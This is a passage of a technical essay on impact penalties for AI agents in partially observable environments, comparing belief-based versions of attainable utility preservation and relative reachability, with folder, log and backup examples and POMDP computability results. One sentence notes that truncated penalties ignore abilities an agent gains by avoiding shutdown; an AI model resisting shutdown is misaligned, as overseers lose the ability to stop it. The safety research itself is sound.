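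SafeLife's environments are far too large for the solvers that computed exact values in the 2022 gridworlds, so an agent has to learn an approximate value function from experience, as it would in most realistic settings. This makes the SafeLife result good evidence about scale. The folder example raises a separate difficulty, because the agent there fails to see a fact about somebody else's system, and a larger grid does not by itself contain such facts.

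Schimpf and Fluri make the most direct criticism of the whole family on this point in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, a post written for AI Safety Camp, a research training programme. They examined relative reachability, AUP and the future-tasks method from Krakovna's 2020 paper, and concluded that all three assume a fully observable environment. They argue that a side-effect method has to predict the future because people care about the delayed effects of an action. But almost every system outside board games is only partly observable, and in chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow quickly. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of human values would therefore cause some side effects, because it would not know all the consequences of its actions.

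They found the problem worst for relative reachability and the future-tasks method. Relative reachability requires a list of all states and knowledge of which one the agent is in. The future-tasks method simulates inaction from the start, and errors accumulate for as long as the agent runs. AUP and the stepwise form of relative reachability restart the comparison at each step, so errors have less time to grow.

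Schimpf and Fluri go further and say such simulations are impossible to compute properly. That seems too strong, because an uncertain forecast can still be useful. The 2018 version of AUP already averages over predicted observations, so it does not need a single correct prediction. The main problem arises when the model is overconfident or underconfident. They acknowledge that their post offers arguments and no experiments, and it does not measure how quickly any of the penalties degrade as predictions get worse.

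They also concede that AUP's dependence on full observability may not be a large problem, because the method should work wherever the agent can learn a value function, and learning one does not require seeing the full state. This fits the expectimax definition and the experience with SafeLife. An agent can learn to predict its future reward from its observations, or from a memory of them, without working out the hidden state.

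The concession does not help with rewards that the agent never receives, such as one for keeping the other team's job running. Designers could supply such rewards in a training environment where they can see everything. Schimpf and Fluri see a difficulty with this too, because values learned in a training environment may be wrong in the real world, and an agent that learns in the real world has no reliable penalty until it has finished learning. For example, it would have to delete some shared folders to learn that deleting them does harm.

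## How can each penalty be written over beliefs, and do the versions agree?

An agent that has only a belief about the world's state can still use AUP, but its designers must decide where in the formula to average over the hidden states, and that choice can reduce a large penalty to zero. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviewed the existing impact measures and listed rewriting them for POMDPs as future work. It suggested comparing sequences of observations and letting the agent predict them with its own imperfect model, but did not write out the penalties in that form. The belief formulas below are inferences from the published definitions for fully visible worlds. The examples are invented, except for three problems borrowed from the planning literature.

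### Three versions of AUP

Version A works out the ordinary AUP penalty separately for each hidden state, then averages the penalties according to the agent's belief $b$:

$$P_A(b,a)=\sum_i\sum_s b(s)\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value attainable under auxiliary reward function $R_i$ after action $a$ by an agent that can see the state, and $\varnothing$ is doing nothing. Version B averages the attainable values first and takes the difference afterwards:

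$$P_B(b,a)=\sum_i\left|\sum_s b(s)\,Q_i(s,a)-\sum_s b(s)\,Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

Version C uses the value that the agent can obtain with the observations it will really have, which is the optimal value in the belief MDP:

$$P_C(b,a)=\sum_i\left|Q_i^*(b,a)-Q_i^*(b,\varnothing)\right|$$

The standard equation for such values, which Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, set out, is

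$$Q_i^*(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o\Pr(o|b,a)\max_{a'}Q_i^*(b_{a,o},a')$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$. The agent chooses its next action $a'$ after the observation, and it has only the new belief to go on.

Designers can scale any of the three, or replace the absolute difference with a truncated one that counts only losses. If the agent sees the whole state at every step, all three equal the penalty that Turner and colleagues defined in 2019. If the agent is certain of the state now but may lose track of it later, A and B still equal that penalty, but C may not.

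### Gains and losses can cancel

Version B never exceeds version A, because the absolute value of an average is never more than the average of the absolute values. The two are equal when an action changes a goal's value in the same direction in every state the agent considers possible. Otherwise gains in some hidden states cancel losses in others.

Suppose an agent can convert a shared data file to a new format, tonight or not at all. Another team's job reads the file, and the auxiliary reward is the share of records the job can read. The file is in a mixture of the old and new formats, so that share is now one half. If the job can read only the new format, converting the file raises the share to 1. If it can read only the old format, the share drops to 0. The agent considers these two hidden states equally likely. The change is $+0.5$ in one and $-0.5$ in the other, so version A's penalty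 is 0.5 and version B's is zero. Version B therefore does not penalize a conversion that has an even chance of ruining the other team's job.

For one auxiliary goal, let $G$ be the action's expected gain, counting only the states where it helps, and $L$ its expected loss, counting only the states where it harms. Version A equals $G+L$ and version B equals $|G-L|$, so they differ by twice the smaller of $G$ and $L$. With truncated differences, A becomes $L$ and B becomes $\max(L-G,0)$. In the file example, $G$ and $L$ are both 0.25, so truncation lowers version A to 0.25 and leaves version B at zero.

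Version C also gives zero here. The agent has no later decision to make, so its attainable value is the average, which is 0.5 with or without the conversion. Any penalty that averages before comparing has this weakness, including the one in Turner's 2018 post.

Version A avoids the cancellation but depends on how the designers describe chance. Suppose the other team has not yet chosen a format and will toss a coin tomorrow. The coin toss then belongs to the transition function, $Q_i(s,a)$ already averages over it, and version A gives zero. If the team tossed the coin yesterday and the agent has not seen the result, version A gives 0.5, even though the agent predicts the same things in both cases. Designers can often switch between the two descriptions. Bryce, Kambhampati and Smith note in *Planning Graph Heuristics for Belief Space Search* that actions with uncertain effects can be translated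 into uncertainty about the initial state. Version C does not change under this translation, because it depends only on what the agent can observe and earn. Krakovna's argument about the person who may eat the sushi amounts to treating chance events as hidden facts, and designers who choose version A have to decide which chance events to treat this way.

Both orders of averaging already appear in the impact literature, though for simpler quantities than attainable utility. Naiff and Goel restate several proposals from a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. One, which uses version A's order, describes the world by a very long list of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and takes the expected distance between the features with and without the agent's action. Another, which uses version B's order, compares the expected value of a utility function given the action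 with its expected value given inaction. Naiff and Goel do not discuss the cancellation.

A and B differ only because of the absolute value, and a 2022 experiment by Turner and colleagues gives indirect evidence of how much that matters. In both of its gridworlds, an agent whose penalty left out the absolute value chose the same policies before the correction as the ordinary AUP agent. If the absolute value never affected behaviour, A and B would lead to the same actions. But both worlds were fully visible and the auxiliary reward functions were random, so the result is weak evidence about an action that helps a particular goal in one hidden state and harms it in another.

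Version A is also more practical because it is linear in the belief, like the reward in an ordinary POMDP. Designers can therefore subtract it from the task reward state by state without changing the type of problem. Versions B and C are not linear, so they need a ρ-POMDP, a more general model that allows any function of the belief as a reward, as *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) explains. Version C also takes by far the most computation, since every auxiliary goal becomes its own POMDP.

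### Values that assume the agent will find out

The averages in version B are an instance of QMDP, a familiar shortcut for solving POMDPs. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes it as solving the fully visible problem and then averaging the resulting values over the belief. This is quick and never gives an answer below the true value, but the answer is often too high because the calculation treats the state as hidden now and perfectly visible from the next step on. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls this assumption crude and points out that it leaves no reason to gather information.

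The error can differ between actions, so it does not always cancel in a penalty, which is a difference between two values. Krale and colleagues give an example in which an agent is in one of two states, $x$ or $y$, with equal probability. It can guess the state, which ends the problem and gives a reward of 1 if the guess is right, or it can wait. It learns nothing by waiting, and the state changes with probability 0.2. Its best option is to guess at once, which has a value of 0.5. Under the QMDP assumption, waiting reveals the state and has a value of $\gamma$, so the shortcut wrongly ranks waiting above guessing.

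The guessing reward can now serve as an auxiliary reward function, with waiting as doing nothing and $\gamma=0.9$. If the state were visible, guessing $x$ instead of waiting would gain 0.1 when the state is $x$, because the reward comes a step earlier, and lose 0.9 when the state is $y$. Version A gives a penalty of 0.5 and version B gives 0.4. In the belief MDP, guessing now is worth 0.5 and guessing one step later is worth 0.45, so version C gives 0.05. Most of the penalty under A and B is for giving up a chance to learn the state, even though the agent never had that chance.

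The assumption holds for the hidden goal in the delayed specification game of Turner and colleagues, because the person eventually reveals that goal in full. A fact about somebody else's system may never be fully revealed.

Version C's lower penalty is sensible in the guessing problem, but a low penalty can also hide harm. Suppose a server holds two backups of another team's data. One is corrupt, the agent cannot tell which, and there is time to restore only one. The auxiliary goal, without discounting, is to restore good data. Deleting the first backup destroys the only good copy with probability 0.5, so versions A and B both give a penalty of 0.5. Version C gives zero because the agent has an even chance of restoring good data both before and after the deletion. A colleague who knew which backup was good would have lost a great deal, but version C measures only what the agent could have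 done with the knowledge it can get.

### Reading a log and erasing it

In the folder example, the agent has seen a mark for recent access and assigns a probability of 0.5 that another team's job depends on the folder. Suppose the mark is only a summary, and a full log lists every program that has used the folder. The agent can read or erase the full log, and either action takes one step. The auxiliary goal is to state once whether the job depends on the folder, with a reward of 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. Only the full log can show whether the job depends on the folder. The discount factor is 0.9.

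If the agent does nothing now, its best plan for this goal is to read the log at the next step and make the statement the step after, which is worth $0.9^2=0.81$. If it reads the log now, it can make the statement at the next step, which is worth 0.90. If it erases the log, it can only guess, which is worth $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. Version C therefore penalises reading by 0.09 and erasing by 0.36. Versions A and B give zero for both, because an agent that could see the dependence would make the correct statement at the next step, for 0.90, whether the log had been read, erased or left alone.

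Erasing the log is a side effect even though it leaves the folder, the job and the dependence between them unchanged, because nobody can find out any longer whether the folder is safe to delete. A state-level penalty can count the log as a missing object if it is on the designers' list. But the penalty would then also apply to an agent that made a perfect copy before erasing the original, which loses no information, unless the list treated the copy as equivalent.

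The same problem appears in planning research. In the tiger problem, as presented in *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018), a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 100, and opening the other gives 0. Listening reveals where the tiger is but reduces the reward by 1. The expected reward is 50 for opening a door at random and 99 for listening first. A planner that relies on state-level values still never listens, because an agent that could see the tiger would have no reason to. A penalty built from the same values therefore places no value on being able to listen.

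Reading has a penalty of 0.09 only because it saves a step, since the agent could read the log one step later anyway. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for reading falls to about 0.01 and the penalty for erasing rises to 0.485. If the server is about to delete the log automatically, then with the original discount factor doing nothing is worth 0.45, so erasing has no penalty and reading has a penalty of 0.45.

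Truncation removes the penalty for reading and leaves the penalty for erasing at 0.36. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected value of information is never negative. An agent can always ignore an observation and do what it would have done anyway. So an action that only adds an observation, and otherwise has the same effects as doing nothing, never gets a truncated version C penalty. But as the off-switch experiments showed, a truncated penalty also ignores the abilities an agent gains by avoiding shutdown.

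How well version C protects the log depends on how unsure the agent is. Before it saw the mark, the agent gave dependence a probability of 0.1. At that belief, an immediate guess is right nine times in ten and is worth $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, the same as waiting a step to read the log, so erasing the log has no penalty. Version C sets the penalty by how much the agent expects the evidence to help, so a confident agent gets little penalty for erasing it, even if its confidence is misplaced.

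### Reaching a state, and knowing it

The three versions also apply to relative reachability, since it is roughly a special case of AUP. Version A averages the loss of reachability over hidden states, while version B averages the reachabilities before taking the loss. Version C measures what the agent can reach using only its observations, so designers must also decide whether the agent has to know that it has arrived.

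Let $G$ be a condition on the world, meaning a set of states. Two possible definitions are

$$R_{\text{state}}(b;G)=\max_\pi\sum_s b(s)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(s;G)}\right]$$

$$R_{\text{known}}(b;G)=\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{M_\pi(b;G)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies that use only observations. $N_\pi$ is the number of steps until the true state satisfies $G$, and $M_\pi$ is the number of steps until the agent's belief gives $G$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0$ the agent must be certain, and the second quantity is then never larger than the first.

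The running example in Bryce and colleagues shows the difference between the two. One of two packages contains a bomb, and dunking that package in a toilet disarms the bomb. Each dunk clogs the toilet until the agent flushes it, and the agent cannot see whether a dunk worked. The plan "dunk the first package, flush, dunk the second" disarms the bomb in either case, though the agent never learns which package held it. Bryce and colleagues call a plan strong if it is certain to reach the goal from every state the agent considers possible.

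Suppose the odds are even and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. In each hidden state, an agent that could see the bomb would need one dunk, so the average of the state-level reachabilities is 0.90. An agent that can't see the bomb disarms it after one step or three, so $R_{\text{state}}=(0.9+0.729)/2=0.8145$. This agent is certain of success only after the third step, so $R_{\text{known}}=0.729$.

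The full version of the puzzle includes a metal detector, which lets the agent find the bomb in one step and disarm it in the next. This raises $R_{\text{known}}$ to 0.81. The other two figures stay the same, since dunking at once is still slightly better when only the bomb's true state counts. If some action broke the detector, only $R_{\text{known}}$ would fall.

Control engineers already treat reducing uncertainty and reaching a goal as separate requirements. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) defines a robot's target as a set of beliefs. One part of the controller reduces the robot's uncertainty while another moves the robot towards its goal.

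For the full log, we consider two conditions, "the job depends on the folder" and "the job does not depend on it", with no discounting and certainty required. The agent cannot change the dependence, so each condition is true with probability 0.5 whatever it does, and the loss under $R_{\text{state}}$ is zero for both reading and erasing. The chance of coming to know that the job depends on the folder is 0.5 if the agent does nothing, because it can still read the log. The chance is also 0.5 if the agent reads now, averaged over what the log may show, but 0 if it erases the log. The other condition has the same probabilities. Relative reachability based on $R_{\text{known}}$ therefore gives a loss of 0 for reading and 0.5 for erasing.

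These figures hold only if the agent calculates the penalty before it reads the log. If it reads the log first and learns that the job depends on the folder, the second condition has a reachability of 0, compared with 0.5 under the baseline belief. The truncated loss, averaged over the two conditions, is then 0.25, and it would be the same if the log had shown the opposite. The agent would be penalized for ruling out something that was never true. Designers can prevent this by averaging over observations before taking the loss, as version C does, or by updating the baseline with the same evidence.

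### Returning to a former belief

If designers treat beliefs simply as the states of a new MDP, they can also ask whether the agent can return to the belief it would have had after doing nothing. If they count only the agent's belief about the dependence, this wrongly penalizes reading the log more than erasing it. Reading the log moves that belief to 0 or 1, and the agent cannot get back to 0.5, so the unreachability penalty is 1. Erasing the log leaves the belief at 0.5, so the penalty is 0.

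| Penalty | Reading the full log | Erasing the full log |
|---|---|---|
| AUP, version A | 0 | 0 |
| AUP, version B | 0 | 0 |
| AUP, version C, absolute | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| AUP, version C, truncated | 0 | 0.36 |
| Relative reachability, true state only | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, state known with certainty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unreachability of the former belief | 1 | 0 |

No single measure is enough, because those that penalise erasing the log fail to penalise other harm. Version C gives zero for the converted file and the deleted backup, where version A gives 0.5. One remedy is to use version A for goals about other people's systems and truncated version C for a few goals about finding things out. This combination would penalise all three harmful actions without penalising reading. It appears to be untested, and someone would have to choose which questions the agent should keep answerable.

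Another problem with returning to a former belief is that exact beliefs rarely recur. Suppose the agent sees a new log summary each day, which contains a mark with probability 0.9 if the job depends on the folder and 0.2 if it does not. Given whether the job depends on the folder, the marks are independent from day to day. Each mark multiplies the odds of dependence by 4.5, and each day without a mark divides them by 8. An agent that starts at even odds will never be at exactly even odds again, because after $m$ days with a mark and $n$ days without, that would require $4.5^m=8^n$, which has no solution in positive whole numbers.

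Robots with continuous sensors are in the same position. *Belief Space Planning Simplified* (2016) notes that for planners which work with a sample of individual beliefs, the probability of arriving at any one of them is zero. The usual answer is a tolerance. The Feedback-based Information Roadmap, or FIRM, is a planner that links small regions of belief space and uses controllers to steer the robot's belief from one region to the next. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) defines each region as

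$$B=\{b:\lVert b-b_c\rVert\le\epsilon\}$$

which is the set of all beliefs within a distance $\epsilon$ of a central belief $b_c$. Even with such regions, as *PRISM* (2026) stresses, it is difficult to determine which beliefs a robot can reach.

With a tolerance of 0.06, the agent in the example can return, because four marks and three days without one, in any order, bring its belief to about 0.445. But no tolerance below 0.5 helps after the agent has read the full log, because its uncertainty about a fixed fact does not come back. FIRM suits robots partly because a robot's uncertainty about its position grows as it moves and shrinks as it takes measurements.

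A tolerance creates two problems. With a stepwise baseline, every change smaller than $\epsilon$ goes unpenalized, so many small changes can add up to a large one. A sharp boundary also means that a tiny difference in belief can switch the penalty on or off. The main result of *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* suggests a way around the second problem. If a reward is Lipschitz-continuous over beliefs, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in belief, then so are the values that follow from it, and a small error in the belief can cause only a proportionally small error in the value. A reward that falls gradually from 1 at the central belief to 0 at distance $\epsilon$ has this property, unlike an all-or-nothing reward for being inside the region, but the guarantee weakens as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

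The choice of distance between beliefs also matters. Suppose the agent was certain that a file was in one folder, and is now certain either that it is in the next folder or that it no longer exists. If distance means the difference in probabilities, both new beliefs are as far as possible from the old one. A distance based on the effort of getting from one state to another would be larger for the missing file, because the agent can move a file back in one step but cannot recreate it.

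Bryce and colleagues study distances of this kind for beliefs that are sets of possible states without probabilities. They combine state-to-state distances in several ways. Taking the maximum assumes that the steps that help in one state also help in the others, while adding the distances assumes that each state needs separate steps. A third method merges the plans for the individual states and counts shared steps once. In the bomb puzzle without a detector, each state needs one dunk, so the maximum is 1 and the sum is 2, but the real plan takes 3 steps because it also needs a flush. They use these estimates to guide a search for plans, where rough figures are enough. In a penalty, underestimates like these would make a change look easier to undo than it is.

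### Which published methods use which version

The AUP penalty of Turner and colleagues and the relative reachability of Krakovna and colleagues supply the state-level values that versions A and B need, but neither paper averages them over hidden states. The published penalty closest to version C is the history-based one in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Like version C, it lets the agent act only on what it will have observed. Suppose one of its utility functions scores a history by the probability, given everything in that history, that the agent's statement about the folder was correct. Without discounting, doing nothing and reading the full log are both worth 1, and erasing the log is worth 0.5. The unscaled penalty is therefore 0 for reading and 0.5 for erasing, without any truncation.

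The large-scale evidence for AUP comes from SafeLife, which used a different kind of penalty. Its auxiliary reward was the output of an encoder, a neural network that compresses each observation into a single number. Turner and colleagues trained the encoder on observations from random exploration. They used it instead of random reward functions, which would have taken far too much experience to learn over such complex observations. Because this reward depends only on what the agent observes, the penalty misses harm that doesn't affect the observations.

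## Can reachability between beliefs be computed?

No algorithm can compute, or even usefully approximate, what an agent can reach in every POMDP when it has to act on its observations. Computation becomes possible with a deadline, with discounting, or when the hidden facts stay fixed. The quantity in question is the highest probability of reaching a set of target states $T$ from a belief $b$:

$$V(b)=\sup_{\pi}\,\Pr{}^{\pi}_{b}(\text{reach } T)$$

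Here $\pi$ ranges over policies that use only observations. The formula has a supremum instead of a maximum because there may be no best policy, only an endless series of better ones. The formula gives $R_{\text{state}}$ without discounting.

Versions A and B of the penalties avoid the problem because they average values calculated as if the state were visible. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that an algorithm can compute those values in polynomial time. The problem affects the penalties that depend on what the agent can observe, including the ones that penalised erasing the log.

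### Why no general algorithm exists

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem of this kind, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, gives a short proof that also rules out approximation. The agent in this proof observes nothing, so a plan is just a fixed list of actions.

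The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Each tile in a given set has one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along both rows. In the POMDP built from this problem, each action lays a tile, and a hidden coin toss determines which row counts. If the top row counts, the agent succeeds with probability $u$, which is that row read as a binary fraction, so 101 gives 0.625. If the bottom row counts, the agent fails with probability $v$, the fraction for that row. The overall chance of success is $\tfrac12u+\tfrac12(1-v)$, which is exactly one half when the rows match.

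Now suppose there are two independent copies, and a plan must succeed in the first and fail in the second. If each copy succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of meeting both requirements is $p(1-p)$, which reaches one quarter only when $p$ is one half. An algorithm that could decide whether any plan succeeds with probability at least one quarter would therefore solve the puzzle.

The last step amplifies a small advantage. Suppose the agent starts each round on the left or the right with equal probability, and wins only from the left. It can repeat a trial that leaves it in place with probability $x$ on the left and $1-x$ on the right, and otherwise sends it back to the start. With $x=0.6$ and ten trials per round, a round ends in a win about 58 times as often as in a loss. About one round in 325 ends in either, but over enough rounds the chance of winning rises to about 98%. Longer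 rounds bring it arbitrarily close to 100%. If $x$ is one half or less, no plan wins more than half the time.

The proof replaces $x$ with the success probability of a plan in another POMDP. An algorithm that could distinguish a value of 1 from a value of at most one half could then decide whether that plan exists, which no algorithm can do. Fijalkow adds that any other number between 0 and 1 can replace one half. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than 0.5 for every POMDP, and always answering 0.5 keeps the error to at most 0.5.

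The same limit applies to penalties. Suppose the target is certain to be reachable if the agent does nothing, but some action takes the agent into one of these POMDPs. That action reduces reachability by $1-V$, so an algorithm that could approximate every such penalty could also approximate $V$.

None of this means that any particular POMDP is hard. Fijalkow and colleagues also point out that every POMDP has a plan of finite length that comes within any chosen margin of the best value. An agent that tries longer and longer plans therefore gets lower bounds that converge to the true value. But it has no general way to know when to stop, because a much longer plan might do far better, as in the game above, where only about one round in 325 ends in a win or a loss. A general algorithm would also need converging upper bounds, which no algorithm can compute for every POMDP.

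### Deadlines, discounting and certainty

With a deadline, the agent has only finitely many plans to compare, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. All known methods can take exponential time on such problems. The AUP penalty in the folder example has a deadline because its auxiliary reward depends on whether the job can run at the end of the week.

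Discounting has a similar effect. It makes approximation possible, although Madani and colleagues proved that no general algorithm can answer the exact threshold question under discounting either. If an agent plans $n$ steps ahead, later events can change its discounted reachability by at most $\gamma_r^n$. This bound falls below 0.01 after 44 steps when $\gamma_r=0.9$ and after 459 steps when $\gamma_r=0.99$. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a planning algorithm, keeps a lower and an upper bound on a discounted value and can bring them as close together as its user wants.

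However, discounting gives little weight to outcomes that take many steps to reach. In *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) consider it inadequate for some safety analyses because it understates the chance of reaching a bad state after many steps. A penalty based on discounted reachability similarly understates the loss of slow recoveries. If restoring a database takes 459 steps, its discounted reachability at $\gamma_r=0.99$ is below 0.01, so an action that makes the restoration impossible adds almost nothing to the penalty.

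An algorithm can also decide whether the agent can reach the target with probability exactly 1. The answer depends only on the belief support, the set of states to which the belief assigns positive probability, because a plan that fails in any of those states is not certain to succeed, however unlikely the state is. The current support, the action and the observation determine the next support. A POMDP with ten states has 1,023 possible supports, so a planner can search a finite MDP whose states are these supports.

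This works only when a single plan succeeds with certainty. In the game with $x=0.6$, the agent can make its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes, but no plan reaches 1. No algorithm can decide in general whether a POMDP has plans whose probability of success comes arbitrarily close to 1.

Designers could build a penalty on belief supports by counting the conditions that the agent could bring about with certainty before an action but not after it. This penalty would always be computable but coarse. Deleting the folder would get the same penalty whether the probability that the job depends on it was 0.5 or 0.012. If an action reduced the chance of reaching some condition from 0.99 to 0.01, the penalty would not count the loss, because the agent could not reach that condition with certainty before the action.

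Changing the auxiliary goals may be a better solution. Fijalkow and colleagues report that, for every POMDP, an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of avoiding a set of bad states forever. A penalty could therefore measure how well the agent can keep the other team's job working, instead of how well it can reach a state in which the job works. This would suit things that already work and need protecting, but it would not measure the agent's ability to repair something broken.

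### Hidden facts that do not change

The main positive result of Fijalkow and colleagues is an algorithm that computes $V(b)$ to within any chosen error for any posterior-deterministic POMDP, a class that includes the folder example. In these POMDPs, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. An agent that knows the state therefore never loses track of it, and the number of states an agent considers possible never grows. The class also includes the tiger problem, provided that opening a door ends it, and problems in which the agent faces one of several fully visible MDPs and does not know which.

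In the original folder example, a planner can compute the value exactly without the new theorem. The agent gets only one reading of the log, so the log's contents can be treated as part of the hidden state. Nothing is then random after the start, and only finitely many beliefs can arise. The variant with a new log summary every day needs the theorem because its beliefs can keep changing forever without repeating.

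The algorithm explores beliefs forward from the initial one and keeps a lower and an upper bound. Three shortcuts make the bounds converge. One drops any state whose probability falls below $\varepsilon/(2|S|)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With six states and an error of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0008. In the daily-summary example, four days without a mark reduce the probability of dependence from 0.5 to about 0.0002, so the algorithm drops that possibility.

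Another shortcut applies where the agent can keep gathering evidence indefinitely. The algorithm then treats whatever the evidence would eventually reveal as already known. An agent that keeps reading daily summaries can become as sure as it likes about whether the job depends on the folder, so its value is the same as if it knew. Where further observations would reveal nothing, only finitely many beliefs can arise, and the algorithm compares the ways of leaving that situation.

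The second shortcut is awkward for undiscounted penalties because it counts an agent as able to find something out even if that would take years of waiting and watching. Suppose the agent erases the full log but the daily summaries continue. It can still learn, to any level of confidence short of certainty, whether the job depends on the folder, so the loss is zero. A deadline or a discount factor would make the erasure count, since the full log would have given the answer at once.

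The known bound on the algorithm's running time is triply exponential, growing roughly like $2^{2^{2^n}}$ for a problem of size $n$. When $n$ is 3, that number has 78 digits. Fijalkow and colleagues do not know whether a much faster algorithm exists.

The class also excludes many ordinary situations. If the other team may start using the folder at any time without the agent noticing, the same observation is compatible with two different next states, so the POMDP is no longer posterior-deterministic. The same is true of a robot whose wheels sometimes slip undetected. The theorem therefore covers facts about other people's systems only while those people leave the systems alone or the agent sees every change.

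### Bounds, and what they do to a difference

Software for checking probabilistic models can often produce useful bounds for POMDPs outside this class. Storm, an open-source example, computes both upper and lower bounds on undiscounted reachability. Fijalkow and colleagues note that such bounds are not guaranteed in general to converge to the true value.

Bork and colleagues obtain upper bounds by replacing the continuum of beliefs with a finite grid. When the agent's belief falls between grid points, their method moves it at random to a neighbouring point, with probabilities chosen so that the average is the original belief. This gives the agent extra information, so it can only raise the value. In the example of the two backups, one of them corrupt, the agent has a 0.5 chance of restoring good data. If the grid contains only beliefs that are certain about which backup is corrupt, the bound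 is 1. Adding the even-odds belief to the grid lowers the bound to the correct value of 0.5.

Grids quickly become large as they get finer. With ten states that look alike to the agent, a grid of quarters has 715 points and a grid of twelfths has 293,930, although the program builds only the points it needs. The program can also stop exploring at some belief and use the average of the visible-state values there, which is again an upper bound. Any fixed policy the agent could carry out gives a lower bound.

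A penalty is a difference between two such values. Let $V_\varnothing$ be the value after doing nothing and $V_a$ the value after the action, with lower bounds $L$ and upper bounds $U$. The truncated loss then satisfies

$$\max(L_\varnothing-U_a,0)\;\le\;\max(V_\varnothing-V_a,0)\;\le\;\max(U_\varnothing-L_a,0)$$

The example of erasing the full log shows that bounds of one kind are not enough. The auxiliary goal is to state correctly whether the job depends on the folder, this time without discounting. The agent starts by assigning probability 1/2 to each answer.

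| Estimate used | Doing nothing | Erasing the log | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Upper bounds (the agent sees the state) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower bounds (the agent always guesses) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Upper bound for doing nothing, lower bound for erasing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lower bound for doing nothing, upper bound for erasing | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing the two upper bounds shows no loss, and neither does comparing the two lower bounds. In other cases, comparing upper bounds could overstate the loss if the bound for doing nothing were the looser one. Here, tighter bounds reveal the loss. Evaluating the policy of reading the log before answering raises the lower bound for doing nothing to 1, and using a grid that includes even odds reduces the upper bound for erasing to 0.5.

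Designers who mainly want to avoid missing harm can subtract the lower bound after the action from the upper bound after doing nothing. This penalty never understates the loss, but it penalises harmless actions by the gap between the bounds. In one benchmark of Bork and colleagues, a refuelling problem with 470 states, the lower bound was 0.45. The upper bound was 0.75 after a minute of computation and 0.58 in a run of up to half an hour. If a harmless action left a problem like this unchanged, its penalty would be 0.30 with the first upper bound and 0.13 with the second, so a slower computer would make the agent more reluctant to act.

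The gap can be much larger. In a benchmark called Crypt, which has about 70,000 states, Storm found the true probability of 0.2 in seconds by listing every belief that could arise. The grid method's upper bound was still 0.94 after half an hour. Using that bound as the value after an action would hide most of the loss.

Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate reachability also depends on the target. Bork and colleagues want to prove that a system is unlikely to reach a bad state, so overestimating the probability of reaching it is cautious. In a reachability penalty, the targets are options worth keeping, so overestimating the agent's ability to reach them after an action makes the action look less harmful than it is.

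For lower bounds, Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, stop exploring at chosen beliefs and use the value of a good fixed policy there. They can tighten the bound by shifting a little probability to turn a belief into one the program has already explored, with a correction that keeps the result a lower bound. Most of their bounds were less than 10% off, on problems with up to tens of thousands of states. An error that is small for a single value may still be larger than the penalty. If the true values are 0.80 and 0.76, the loss is 0.04, but if the bound for the first is 10% too low and the second is exact, the computed values are 0.72 and 0.76, which show no loss.

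### Planning heuristics and learned beliefs

Planning heuristics take less computation, but most of them come with no guarantee about whether they overestimate or underestimate reachability. If the state-to-state distances that Bryce and colleagues combine are exact, their maximum never exceeds the number of steps a plan needs to be sure of success, so it never underestimates $R_{\text{known}}$ when certainty is required. The sum of the distances can err either way. In the bomb puzzle without a detector, it is one step shorter than the real plan, so it overestimates reachability. But if one action solved the problem in both hidden states, the sum would be two when one step was enough, so it would underestimate reachability.

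To save time, Bryce and colleagues also tested heuristics that use only a sample of the possible states. If a penalty is computed this way and the sample happens to leave out the state in which the other team needs the folder, the penalty won't include the harm to that team from deleting it.

Many agents use recurrent neural networks instead of calculating beliefs. These networks compress the history of actions and observations into a fixed-length list of numbers. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2024) points out that the compressed history is not guaranteed to retain what the agent needs. For instance, if the network loses the mark that the agent saw in the access log, the estimated probability of dependence may drop from 0.5 back to 0.1, which would lower the AUP penalty for deleting the folder.

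Their alternative learns a simplified model of the environment and a rule for updating beliefs in that model. It comes with bounds on how far the resulting values can be from the true ones. Training requires access to the true state, which a simulator or extra laboratory sensors can provide. In the folder example, the designers would have to include other teams' jobs in the simulator, so they would need to have thought of those jobs beforehand.

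The training also minimises average error over the histories that the agent's policy tends to produce. A penalty needs accurate values for actions that the agent considers but usually rejects, such as deleting a shared folder, and the errors on those can be large even when the average error is small. The error could go in either direction, so designers cannot correct for it by choosing the more cautious of two bounds.

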